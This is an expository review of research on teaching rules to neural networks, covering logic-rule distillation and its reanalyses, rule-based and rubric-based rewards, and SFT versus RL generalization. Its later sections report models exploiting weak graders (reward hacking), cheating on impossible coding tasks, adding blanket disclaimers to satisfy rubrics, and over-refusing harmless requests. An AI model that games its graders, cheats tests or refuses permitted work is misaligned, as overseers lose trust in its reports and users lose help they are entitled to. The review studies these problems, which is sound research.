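A network can also satisfy an if-then rule by never making the "if" part true. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) removed the labels for all images of 6 from a training set and supplied a rule in their place: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network trained with the semantic loss never classified an upside-down 6 as a 9, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only rule violations, but it recognized none of the 6s. The two systems that did learn the digit recognized 92 and 98 percent of the 6s, and they often classified the upside-down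 images as 9s, which made the "if" part true.

### Ruling out the wrong concepts

Adding rules can help by eliminating wrong readings. In another experiment, Takemura and Inoue began with four sums that allowed three readings of the digits 2, 3 and 4. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 left only the correct reading, and one system's accuracy on the digits rose from 41 to 97 percent. Another system stayed at 19 percent, and two more sums made no difference. So training may fail to find the correct reading even when the rules allow no other.

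It can also be hard to tell whether a set of rules has only one interpretation. Four digits have few enough possibilities to list, but Takemura and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for every large set of rules.

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves. In the example with four images, labeling the 1 also determines which image is the 2 and leaves only two readings. For the film-review classifier, the main dataset that Hu and colleagues used includes labels for phrases as well as whole sentences. The classifier is therefore trained directly to judge clauses, and would be penalized for misjudging a sentence's second clause to make the sentence agree with it.

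Most of the evidence on reasoning shortcuts comes from small networks and handwritten digits, and it may not carry over directly to language models. But rules in ordinary language also depend on concepts. A model could learn to avoid all refusals that the person or program checking its training responses would call judgmental, and its concept of "judgmental" could still differ from that of the person who wrote the rule.

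## A rule as a teacher's answers: logic-rule distillation and its reanalysis

To get a network that could follow a rule without projection, Hu and colleagues trained it to imitate its own projected predictions.

### One training step

A single network plays both parts. The student is the network as it stands, and the teacher is the same network after projection. Each training step goes as follows:

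1. The program takes a small batch of labeled sentences and computes the student's probabilities for each. If a sentence has the A-but-B form, it also runs the student on clause B alone.
2. It projects these probabilities toward the rule, which gives the teacher's probabilities.
3. It measures the student's error against the true labels and against the teacher, and adds the two with weights.
4. It changes the student slightly to reduce the total. This makes the teacher out of date, so the next step builds a new one.

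The total is

(1 − π) × (error against the true label) + π × (error against the teacher),

where π is the imitation weight. For sentiment, Hu and colleagues set π = 1 − 0.95^t. In the experiments that Krishna and colleagues ran with the published code, t counts passes through the training data. The teacher then has 5 percent of the weight in the first pass, about half in the fourteenth and 64 percent in the twentieth.

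In the earlier example, the student gave "The acting is superb, but the film is dull" a 60 percent chance of being positive, and the teacher gave it 12 percent. The true label is negative, or 0 percent. When the student's errors against the teacher and the label have equal weight, training on both amounts to training toward the average of 12 and 0, which is 6 percent. Training on the label alone would have pushed the student in the same direction and slightly further.

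The teacher adds little when the label agrees with the rule, and it pushes the student away from the label when the two disagree. For a sentence without "but", projection changes nothing, so the teacher's probabilities are identical to the student's. The rule can therefore influence training only through examples of the A-but-B form, which make up only 11.1 percent of the training sentences and 3.5 percent of the shorter phrases that Hu and colleagues also trained on. The labels on most of these examples already teach the same thing as the rule.

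Distillation has more opportunity to affect the student on unlabeled sentences, where the student has only the teacher's predictions to learn from. Hu and colleagues found that adding such sentences improved accuracy further when labels were scarce.

### The gains reported in 2016

On SST2, the main collection of film reviews, the base network labeled 87.2 percent of test sentences correctly, the distilled student 88.8 percent and the teacher 89.3 percent. The student improved less on a second collection of film reviews (0.3 points) and on product reviews (0.7 points).

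Hu and colleagues emphasized that the student, used without the rule, did better than an ordinary network with projection added after training, which scored 87.9 percent. They took this to confirm that distillation "transfers the structured knowledge into the neural parameters effectively".

A gain of 1.6 points on SST2 means about 29 more of the 1,821 test sentences are classified correctly. Only about 210 test sentences have the A-but-B form. If the rule produced the whole gain, the student must have gone from wrong to right on about 14 percent of these A-but-B sentences. That is possible, but an overall score is weak evidence for it.

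The student kept less than a quarter of the teacher's gain over the base network on named-entity recognition, compared with about three quarters on the film reviews. Named-entity recognition means finding names in text and sorting them into categories such as people and organizations. The base network had an F1 score of 89.55, the student 89.93 and the teacher 91.18.

Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of rule. Some of their naming rules restrict which tag may follow which. Another is that items in a list probably belong to the same category, so that in "1. Juventus, 2. Barcelona" the second name is a football club and not a city. The teacher can apply such rules because it evaluates several tags together. The student largely predicts each tag separately, so it could match the teacher's probabilities for every word and still produce a forbidden pair. The student may be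 unable to represent this kind of rule, in which case more training wouldn't help.

### One hundred training runs

Training begins from random weights, and on a dataset as small as SST2 the starting point strongly affects accuracy. Krishna and colleagues trained the base network 100 times using only whole-sentence labels, changing only the random seed. Accuracy ranged from 83.5 to 87.2 percent, a spread more than twice the gain Hu and colleagues attributed to distillation.

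They then ran the original code with its original settings, including the phrase labels, and averaged each version over 100 seeds.

| System | All sentences, as reported by Hu and colleagues | All sentences, average found by Krishna and colleagues | A-but-B sentences only, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | 87.2 | 87.66 | 80.25 |
| Distilled student | 88.8 | 87.97 | 82.17 |
| Base network with projection | 87.9 | 88.73 | 89.56 |
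| Distilled network with projection (the teacher) | 89.3 | 88.77 | 89.13 |

The averages reverse the comparison that had seemed to favor distillation. Across all sentences, the student does worse than the base network with projection. Distillation corrects about 4 of the 210 A-but-B sentences, and projection corrects about 20.

The last row is the strongest evidence that the student had not absorbed the rule. Had it done so, projection would have had little left to correct, but projection raised its accuracy by another 7 points. The result was also no better than projecting a network trained without a teacher.

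Distillation had even less effect in a second set of runs, which did not use the phrase labels. It raised accuracy on A-but-B sentences from 78.69 to 79.04 percent, while projection raised it to 83.40. Krishna and colleagues found a statistically significant effect for projection but not for distillation. Their threshold was strict (0.001), so the test could have missed a small effect, but a gain of a third of a point would be of little use anyway.

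They also used KL divergence to measure how far projection moved each network's predictions on A-but-B sentences. The average was 0.27 for the base network and 0.26 for the student, so by this measure distillation had brought the student hardly any closer to the rule.

### A network that came closer without being given the rule

The networks described so far represent each word by a list of numbers, called a word vector, that is the same in every sentence. ELMo, a language model trained on millions of sentences, computes a word's vector from the whole sentence around it. Krishna and colleagues fed ELMo's vectors into the same small network and trained both ELMo and the network on the sentence labels, without a rule or a teacher.

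Accuracy on A-but-B sentences rose from 78.69 to 86.51 percent. Projection added another 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and the KL divergence fell to 0.13.

The improvement was concentrated in sentences containing "but" or a negation, which made up about 32 of the roughly 53 additional test sentences that the network got right. That is about 7 percent of all such sentences, compared with 1.5 percent of the others. After training, the vectors of words within the same clause also resembled one another, a pattern missing from the fixed vectors. To follow the rule, a network needs a way to tell the two clauses apart, and ELMo apparently provided one.

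Krishna and colleagues conclude that ELMo learns the rule implicitly. The evidence is good but incomplete, because they didn't alter the clause information inside the network to see whether its answers changed. The KL figure also depends on confidence as well as on rule-following. Suppose a network gives both the whole sentence and clause B a 90 percent chance of being positive. It agrees with the rule perfectly, but projection would still make it more confident, so it would score 0.10 by the formula Krishna and colleagues use. ELMo's advantage on this measure may come partly from higher confidence in its answers.

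Still, general training on language brought the network much closer to the rule than lessons from a teacher built to follow it.

### Which clause the network relies on

*An Analysis of Logic Rule Dissemination in Sentiment Classifiers* (Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly, 2022) uses a score called PERCY to check whether networks base their correct labels on clause B.

The score starts from LIME, a method that removes words from a sentence at random, records how the prediction changes, and estimates how much each word contributed. A word has a positive weight if it pushes toward "positive" and a negative weight if it pushes toward "negative". PERCY multiplies the positive weights by the network's probability for "positive", and the size of the negative weights by its probability for "negative". It then compares the two clauses. A sentence counts as a success if it meets three conditions:

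- the network's label is correct;
- the words of clause B contribute more than those of clause A;
- the difference between the clauses is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The 2022 study tested 16 classifiers, one for each combination of four kinds of word vectors, with or without distillation, and with or without further training of the vectors. Each succeeded on less than 25 percent of the A-but-B sentences.

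*PERCY* (Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly, 2023) later reported a larger study, which covered 40 classifiers, added a collection of tweets, and included similar rules for "yet", "though" and "while". The best PERCY score was 24.7 percent, for a distilled network with ELMo vectors that labeled 82 percent of the same sentences correctly. The simplest network scored 13.4 percent without distillation and 13.2 percent with it. The classifiers' ranking by accuracy gave almost no indication of their ranking by PERCY score.

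Gupta and colleagues say that distillation brought almost no improvement on any measure, but their tables include some larger changes. On the tweets, distillation raised one recurrent network from 6.4 to 11.6 percent. On the film reviews, it lowered a network with fine-tuned ELMo vectors from 22.6 to 14.6 percent. The effect looks erratic, which is not what one would expect from a method that reliably transfers a rule.

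### Problems with the PERCY score

A score under 25 percent doesn't show that the networks relied on the wrong clause in the remaining sentences. Some of those sentences had the wrong label, and others may have failed only the significance condition, which is hard to meet with so few words. If clause B is "I loved it", a network that relied entirely on "loved" might not show a statistically significant difference between the clauses, because the other two words would contribute almost nothing. In a later paper, *A Mask-based Logic Rules Dissemination Method for Sentiment Classifiers*, Gupta, Bouadjenek and Robles-Kelly (2023) dropped this condition and compared only the five highest-scoring words in each clause.

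The score can also be too high. If a network gives a sentence a 90 percent probability of being negative, PERCY multiplies the weights of all its positive words by 0.1. When clause A is positive and clause B is negative, this shrinks A's contribution, however much A influenced the network.

And for many sentences the choice of clause hardly matters. One tweet in the later paper reads "michael keaton is my favorite batman but lori lightfoot is my favorite beetlejuice". Both halves are positive, so a network that relies on the first half still classifies the tweet correctly. In the 40-classifier study, a reviewer calls a film "gorgeously strange" before the "but" and afterwards says that it "refuses to spell things out for viewers". The network classified this review as positive based on clause A, as most human readers probably would.

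Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that attribution methods are imperfect. To check their results, they repeated the scoring with two alternatives to LIME, called SHAP and integrated gradients, and found that the three methods ranked the classifiers similarly. But some of the agreement is too regular. These are the film-review scores, in percent, for one type of network with three kinds of context-dependent word vectors:

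| Word vectors | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 22.29 | 20.28 | 19.27 |
| BERT | 20.38 | 18.37 | 17.37 |
| SentiBERT | 8.88 | 6.86 | 5.87 |

Each SHAP score is 2 points below the LIME score, and each score in the last column is 1 point below the SHAP score, to within a few hundredths of a point. The film-review results for all 24 classifiers with these vectors show the same kind of pattern, with gaps of almost exactly 0, 1, 2 or 3 points. One sentence changes a score by about 0.09 points, so the gaps between three separate measurements should have varied much more. The agreement between them is therefore poor evidence that the scores are robust, at least for these classifiers, which include the one with the best score.

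The study's reported accuracy of 97.5 percent for a convolutional network with fine-tuned ELMo vectors is also puzzling. Krishna and colleagues had found an average of 86.5 percent for a very similar network on the same kind of sentence. The studies' different data splits seem unlikely to explain the 11-point difference.

PERCY addresses the right question, but its numbers are only weak evidence. The main evidence against the 2016 method is the averages over 100 runs.

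### A rule that is only roughly true

Those averages measure accuracy, but a student could follow the rule and still get the wrong label if the rule is wrong. Krishna and colleagues had nine people rate each test sentence that contained "but" or a negation. Many turned out to have no clear sentiment. Seven of the nine raters called "the fight scenes are fun, but it grows tedious" neutral, although the rule would make it negative. In another review, De Niro and McDormand give solid performances, but the story lets them down. The collection labels this review positive, so a network that followed the rule would be marked wrong, even though only one of the nine raters agreed with that label.

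Projection helped less as Krishna and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences, and it lowered accuracy on the clearest ones. Either the rule fails for some of these sentences, or the network misclassifies clause B when given that clause alone, but the results don't show which. In both cases, the network's prediction from the whole sentence was more accurate than the rule's.

The value of the rule also varies with the type of text. *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* describes a blunt way of enforcing it: deleting everything before "but" so that the network sees only clause B. On A-but-B sentences in SST2, accuracy rose from 79.0 to 88.7 percent. It rose from 74.0 to 76.7 percent on a second film-review collection and fell from 73.1 to 69.2 percent on product reviews. The margins of error on the product reviews overlap, so the fall may be chance, but there is no sign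 of the large gain seen on SST2. A customer who writes "the battery is weak but it arrived on time" may not be recommending the product, even though clause B is positive.

This weakens the evidence that the student didn't learn the rule only a little. The rule works well on the SST2 test set as a whole, since both ways of enforcing it reach about 89 percent on A-but-B sentences. A student that had learned the rule should have come close to that figure, but the average was 82 percent. The student fell well short even though the test sentences came from the same collection as the training sentences.

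The size of the networks is a more serious limitation. The base network has a single layer that scans for short word patterns, so perhaps no teacher could have taught it a rule about clauses. Krishna and colleagues tried projection on their ELMo network, but not distillation. Their study therefore leaves open whether a more capable student would have learned more from distillation.

### Written rules and language models

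Later work with language models had more favorable results, though it used a different kind of teacher. *Distilling Rule-based Knowledge into Large Language Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used a form of context distillation. The teacher has the rule written out in its prompt, while the student starts as the same model and sees only the question. The rule can be anything the model can read and follow, so no formula is needed.

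Their simplest rule defines a new operation, written @@@, which adds two numbers and then adds 1, so 12 @@@ 13 is 26. The other two are closer to the rules that developers care about. One requires the model to refuse harmful requests, even when the user asks it to play a character without limits, but still answer harmless ones. The other requires it to be negative about the environmental policies of a fictional President Bob and positive about the rest of his politics.

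The model had 13 billion weights and did not always follow the written rules. Yang and colleagues therefore corrected its mistakes by hand and trained the teacher on the corrected answers first, with the rule still in the prompt.

After 64 training examples in this preparatory step, the teacher used the right tone about President Bob 90 percent of the time with the rule in its prompt. Without the rule, it did so 49.4 percent of the time, about the same as a model with no training. The training had made the teacher better at using the rule when it was in the prompt, but the teacher had retained almost nothing of the rule itself.

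The student did better. With the same number of examples and no rule in its prompt, it averaged 78.2 percent. A model trained on the questions and correct answers alone averaged 70.3. Most of the difference lay in where they stopped applying the negative half of the rule:

| Trained on 64 examples | Negative about environmental policy | Positive about other policies |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 85.2 | 55.4 |
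| Distilled student, no rule in prompt | 83.8 | 72.6 |
| Teacher, rule in prompt | 88.8 | 91.2 |

The model trained on answers had learned something closer to "be negative about Bob", and it was wrongly negative about his other policies almost half the time. The distilled student made this mistake less often, but still in more than a quarter of cases, so it had only partly learned where the rule applies.

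Two of the experiments tested the models only slightly beyond their training data. Yang and colleagues trained models on the new operation with numbers of up to two digits and tested them on numbers of three or four digits. The distilled student consistently did better than the model trained on answers. For the refusal rule, the test used role-playing prompts and questions that were absent from training. Averaged over refusing harmful questions and answering harmless ones, the student scored 82.4 percent, compared with 76.0 for the model trained on answers and 85.9 for the teacher.

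Yang and colleagues also tested how well a student can learn a rule from the teacher's answers alone. In the main method, the student matches the teacher's internal activity at every layer as well as its output probabilities. When the student matched only the probabilities, accuracy on the @@@ operation fell from 97.4 to 28.2 percent with 32 examples, and from 55.8 to 3.2 percent with 8. The student had trouble even though these tests used numbers like those in training.

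The result comes from one model and very few examples, and more data might narrow the gap. But it suggests that a teacher's outputs can be a poor way to convey a rule even when the teacher is given the rule. Matching the teacher's internal activity is straightforward here because student and teacher began as the same model, but it isn't always possible. A developer who trains on another company's model usually has only its written answers.

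*Can LLMs Reason with Rules?* (2024) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 10,703 written rules of inference and held out 943 others for testing. Tasks included supplying the conclusion that follows from a premise. This tests whether a model can complete rules it hasn't seen, which is a different skill from applying a known rule in an unfamiliar situation.

Two 2026 studies of distillation without explicit rules seem at first to disagree. According to *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026), students often do much worse on data unlike their training data. Ordinary distillation weights every example equally, so the student has to imitate the teacher even where the teacher relies on an accidental association. The paper proposes weighting each example according to how stable the teacher's prediction is. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026)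 reports that distilled students generalize better than models fine-tuned in the standard way and memorize less of their training text. Of 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized and an ordinarily trained model had not, the student memorized only 18.

The two findings are compatible. A memorized passage is a single item, so the student has few chances to learn it from the teacher. But an accidental association can affect the teacher's answers to thousands of questions, and training rewards the student for copying it each time.

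## A rule as a reward

A student that copies a teacher's answers gets credit for matching the teacher's wording as well as for following the rule. A reward can give credit only for following the rule. If refusals should contain a short apology, every short apology can earn the same credit, whatever its wording. The rule-based rewards that Mu and colleagues developed at OpenAI are a good first example because their rules are few and explicit.

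### From a written policy to a score

Mu and colleagues begin with two documents, a content policy and a behavior policy. The content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behavior policy assigns each category a type of response. A request for malware should get a brief refusal. A request for suicide methods should get a gentler refusal, with an apology that acknowledges the user's emotional state. A harmless request on the same subjects, such as one for a historical summary, should get a full answer.

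Turning these policies into a reward takes five steps:

1. The researchers write 21 yes-or-no statements about responses, which they call propositions.
2. The grader model estimates the probability of each proposition. The researchers tuned its instructions on 518 responses that they had labeled by hand. The largest grader was right about 93.6 percent of the propositions, and the smallest about 43.8 percent.
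3. The program combines these probabilities to estimate how likely the response is to belong to each of five classes, which range from ideal to containing disallowed content.
4. Each probability gets a weight. To fit the weights, the program uses sets of four generated responses whose correct ranking follows from the policy. It penalizes any pair in which the better response isn't at least one point ahead in total reward. There are only about 20 weights for each type of response, so this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.
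5. During reinforcement learning, the program adds the weighted sum to the ordinary helpfulness score of each response that the model writes.

Suppose a user asks for a program that steals passwords. This made-up example uses only four propositions, with weights of +0.5 for an apology, +1 for a refusal, −1.5 for judgmental language and −3 for disallowed content.

| Response | Apology | Refusal | Judgmental | Disallowed | Rule score | Helpfulness score | Total |
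|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.42 | 0.50 | 1.92 |
| "I can't help with that. You should be ashamed." | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.01 | −0.38 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| A working program | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 | −2.92 | 2.00 | −0.92 |

The helpfulness score alone would rank the working program highest. Adding the rule score reverses the order. Each response is then more than a point ahead of the next, so these weights need no further adjustment for this set.

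The model receives only the totals, so the second response's score doesn't show that it lost points for the insult. The model can learn this only from many scores on many responses. If its judgmental refusals were also its longest, it could raise its score by learning to be brief, and might still insult people.

### What the 2024 results tested

Mu and colleagues compared three large models. The first was trained only for helpfulness, the second also on human ratings of safety, and the third with the rule-based reward. Their main measure was an F1 score, which here combines the share of responses without disallowed content and the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse. In a blind evaluation by members of the research team, the rule-based model scored 97.1 and the model trained on human ratings scored 91.7.

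This gap arose mostly because the human-ratings model, which never produced disallowed content, refused 15 percent of harmless requests. The model trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8. The rule-based model beat it by 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so the difference could be chance.

The test prompts came from two outside collections. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and WildChat contains real conversations with chatbots. On a larger set of unsafe WildChat requests, the rule-based model avoided disallowed content 96.0 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for the helpfulness-only model and 99.8 percent for the model trained on human ratings.

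The test prompts were therefore new, but none introduced a new area of harm or a new rule. Mu and colleagues removed 52 XSTest prompts that fell outside their content policy, and they selected the WildChat requests with the same moderation model that had helped them choose training prompts.

A smaller experiment in the same study says more about rewards and copying. The full method also includes supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses before reinforcement learning starts, and Mu and colleagues tried leaving out each part. These are the shares of requests for which a medium-sized model refused in the ideal style:

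| Training | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness examples only | 0.0 |
| Ideal responses, no reinforcement learning yet | 56.2 |
| Ideal responses, then reward for helpfulness only | 0.0 |
| No ideal responses, rule-based reward | 61.7 |
| Ideal responses, then rule-based reward | 76.7 |

The model learned the style about as well from the reward as from the examples, even though the reward training showed it no correct refusals. The style learned from examples disappeared completely when later training rewarded only helpfulness. But the test used much the same propositions as the reward, on familiar kinds of requests, so it measures how well the model learned to satisfy the grader, not how well it would apply the rule to other kinds of requests.

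### From a few rules to thousands of rubrics

Mu and colleagues expected their method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay. Developers have since extended it to such tasks by using a separate rubric for each prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes this as a standard way to train language models on tasks without checkable answers.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for the reward. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes something the response should avoid. The reward is the sum of the absolute weights of the wanted criteria the response meets and the unwanted ones it avoids, divided by the sum of all the absolute weights. For example, if the weights are 5, 3 and −2, a response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the third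 scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

Criteria written for a single question change what a model can learn from the reward. A rule about apologies applies to thousands of requests, while a criterion such as "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy" applies to one medical question. The model can carry over to other questions only habits that satisfy many different criteria, such as answering carefully or including every fact that might be on the list.

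### Why a reward might teach more than examples, and why it might not

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to continue text that someone else wrote. When people use the model, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Reinforcement learning trains it on the text it produces. If it tends to lecture users, those lectures lower its reward, whereas a collection of perfect refusals might never show it what to avoid. It can also find its own way of satisfying the rule, since a particular teacher's phrases don't earn extra reward unless the grader favors them.

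However, training strengthens whatever the grader scores highly, whether or not it follows the rule. The model also learns only from responses it produces, so if it never produces a good one, there is no good behavior for the reward to strengthen. Korbak and colleagues showed that rewards and constraints can define the same ideal target, so any advantage over copying has to come from how training approaches that target.

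### Learning to satisfy the grader

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions with rubrics. The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. They then used three leading models from different companies to check the graders' decisions.

At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training grader were rejected by all three judges. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent. The weak grader had agreed with the judges on 83 percent of medical criteria before training, but reinforcement learning favors the responses that a grader mistakenly scores too high.

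The most common mistake was giving full credit to a response that met only part of a criterion. If a criterion requires a drug and its dose, for example, the grader might accept a response that gives only the drug. Other mistakes included crediting claims that the response only implied and accepting text merely because it was on roughly the right topic. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about one-seventh as many.

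To gauge whether the model had absorbed the rubric, the researchers also put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, collected its responses, and calculated how much less likely the same model was to write them without the rubric. A small gap means that the model behaves much the same with or without the rubric in its prompt. With the strong grader, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training. With the weak one, it stopped narrowing partway through and sometimes widened again, while the training reward continued to rise. During that period, the model was earning more reward without getting any closer to following the rubric.

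Problems remained even with a better grader. When a model was trained with the strong grader on medical questions, the three judges preferred its response on 85.8 percent of prompts if they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent if they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

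A likely explanation is that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for containing something. Listing facts that an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or padded. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that the response should advise the user to consult a healthcare provider. A model can satisfy it by adding the same disclaimer to every answer, without reasoning about safety. The disclaimer is surface behavior, much like a teacher's habitual phrase, except that the model found it by itself.

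Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once and did not test their explanation by changing the balance of the rubrics. The judges are also language models, which may make the same mistakes as the graders. Still, the same judges reached different verdicts with and without the rubric, and that difference is hard to dismiss.

Other researchers are trying to detect or reduce the problem. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a grader known biases so they can identify when a model starts to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the model can't optimize for a fixed list. This raised the scores a stronger judge gave the model by up to 3 percent on one outside benchmark and up to 7 percent on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing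 defective rubrics before training.

Code can check some simple rules, such as a word limit, which leaves less room for grading mistakes. Even then, a model may learn the particular rules it trained on without getting better at following others. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) tested models on unfamiliar constraints of this sort and found that most had overfitted to a small set of familiar ones. In *VerIF* (2025), by contrast, a model trained with reinforcement learning on five types of constraint also improved on most types absent from its training.

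### Changing the rules after training

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of the two kinds of training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). It used two tasks with changeable rules. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left".

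All the models started from the same checkpoint of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning. Each was then trained in one of the two ways, with the same amount of computation. The table gives the percentage of card games solved and of navigation steps chosen correctly under the changed rules.

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After more supervised fine-tuning |
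|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The pattern is consistent, but it comes more from supervised fine-tuning making the model worse than from reinforcement learning making it better. Reinforcement learning gained only about 3 points on the card game. Those gains also depended on letting the model revise its answers after a program checked them. With only one check, reinforcement learning improved the text version of the game by 0.48 points.

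Reinforcement learning had other limits. Every run on the card game failed without supervised fine-tuning first, because the original model rambled and its outputs produced no useful reward signal. Reinforcement learning also couldn't repair a starting checkpoint that had already had too much supervised fine-tuning, and the model kept playing by the old rule.

The prompt stated the current rule in both training and testing, so the experiment tests whether training on one rule stops the model from following a different one in the prompt. It doesn't test whether the model can apply a rule in new situations when the prompt doesn't state it, which is what developers want from a rule they train in.

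### Are varied examples enough?

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the problem came from prompts that never changed. If jacks count as 10 in every training example, using the sentence that states this rule doesn't help the model fit the training data.

They tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models trained with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test gave the moves new names. A model trained only on correct moves solved none of the test puzzles. The researchers then set up a fake test, in which the prompt gave the new names but the scoring program accepted only the old ones. The same model solved 93 percent of these puzzles, which shows that it could still solve them but used the old names despite the instructions.

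The remedy was to rename the moves at random in every training example. A second change was to train on examples that included step-by-step reasoning. These are the percentages of Sokoban puzzles that one of their two models, from the Qwen family, solved after each kind of training:

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed with arbitrary symbols | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
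| Correct moves only | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| Correct moves, varied names | 91 | 84 | 9 |
| Reasoning examples | 100 | 22 | 28 |
| Reasoning examples, varied names | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 55 | 10 |

Varied names taught the model to read the instructions but did not help with harder puzzles. Reasoning examples did help with harder puzzles, and combining the two worked better than reinforcement learning on both tests. The card game gave similar results, except that reinforcement learning did better for one model with five cards.

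The comparison isn't entirely even, since Lin and colleagues list no reinforcement-learning run with varied names. The reasoning examples also came from another model that had learned each task through reinforcement learning. A model can evidently learn a method that works in new cases by copying, but in this experiment the model it copied had first learned that method through reinforcement learning.

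A second reply is that training may have been too short. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained models on worked solutions to mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects. Performance on several of these tests fell at first and then recovered, so stopping early would have made the training appear not to generalize. After eight passes through the data, a 14-billion-weight model's score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 percent. Even training on worked solutions to a simple number game raised the score to 53.0 percent.

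The models learned different things depending on their ability. Stronger ones appeared to learn procedures such as checking a step and going back. Weaker ones mostly wrote longer answers, which suggests that they had copied only the look of careful reasoning. The training also made models less safe. They sometimes answered harmful requests after reasoning, for instance, that the answer was "for educational purposes".

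Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to the amount of data. Their reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while ordinary supervised fine-tuning used one correct solution. Supervised fine-tuning on the same total number of attempts, including wrong ones, did about as well as reinforcement learning on tests outside mathematics. One mixture of attempts did better, but 90 percent of it came from the model that reinforcement learning had produced.

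Together, these replies undermine the claim that supervised fine-tuning memorizes and reinforcement learning generalizes. Having many varied examples matters more than whether the model is trained on answers or scores. Reinforcement learning still has a practical advantage because the model generates many different attempts at each problem during training.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

The behavior that developers most care about can't be defined as exactly as the rules of a card game. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested how far the effects of rewarding good conduct generalize. Their team at OpenAI described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model then generated realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, including health, law and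 engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. In one, a user can't find a medical trial that the assistant supposedly cited earlier and asks about it. A good answer retracts the claim and doesn't invent another source.

These conversations made up 5 percent of the model's reinforcement-learning data, and the other 95 percent was standard. A baseline model was trained on standard data alone with the same amount of computation. The researchers compared the two on 53 evaluations built by other teams or for earlier projects, covering deception, cheating on coding tasks, health advice and more. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, or 83 percent, and scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Its gains were statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and its losses were significant on 3.

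Tests on new subjects gave stronger evidence of transfer. When the added conversations were all about health, the model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On a test with impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for honest behavior rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In the reverse experiment, a model whose added conversations excluded health and science improved on health evaluations.

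Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that the gains depended on what they rewarded. When they trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following, it did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait reward produced significant gains on seven.

The gains were also fairly resistant to adversarial prompting. When the models were prompted to act as a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both responded about equally well to a prompt for careful advice.

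In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. The trait-trained model's medical answers got worse, but its score on a general set of alignment questions fell by only 0.07, compared with 0.46 for the other model. The other model had not been through this stage of reinforcement learning, so, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, any large amount of reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

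### A rule or a disposition?

The health experiment is impressive evidence of generalization, but it's less clear that the model generalized a rule. The health criteria cover matters such as unsupported medical claims and contain no instructions about coding tests. There is no particular reason to expect a model that learned exactly those criteria to stop cheating on code, so this model learned something broader than the text.

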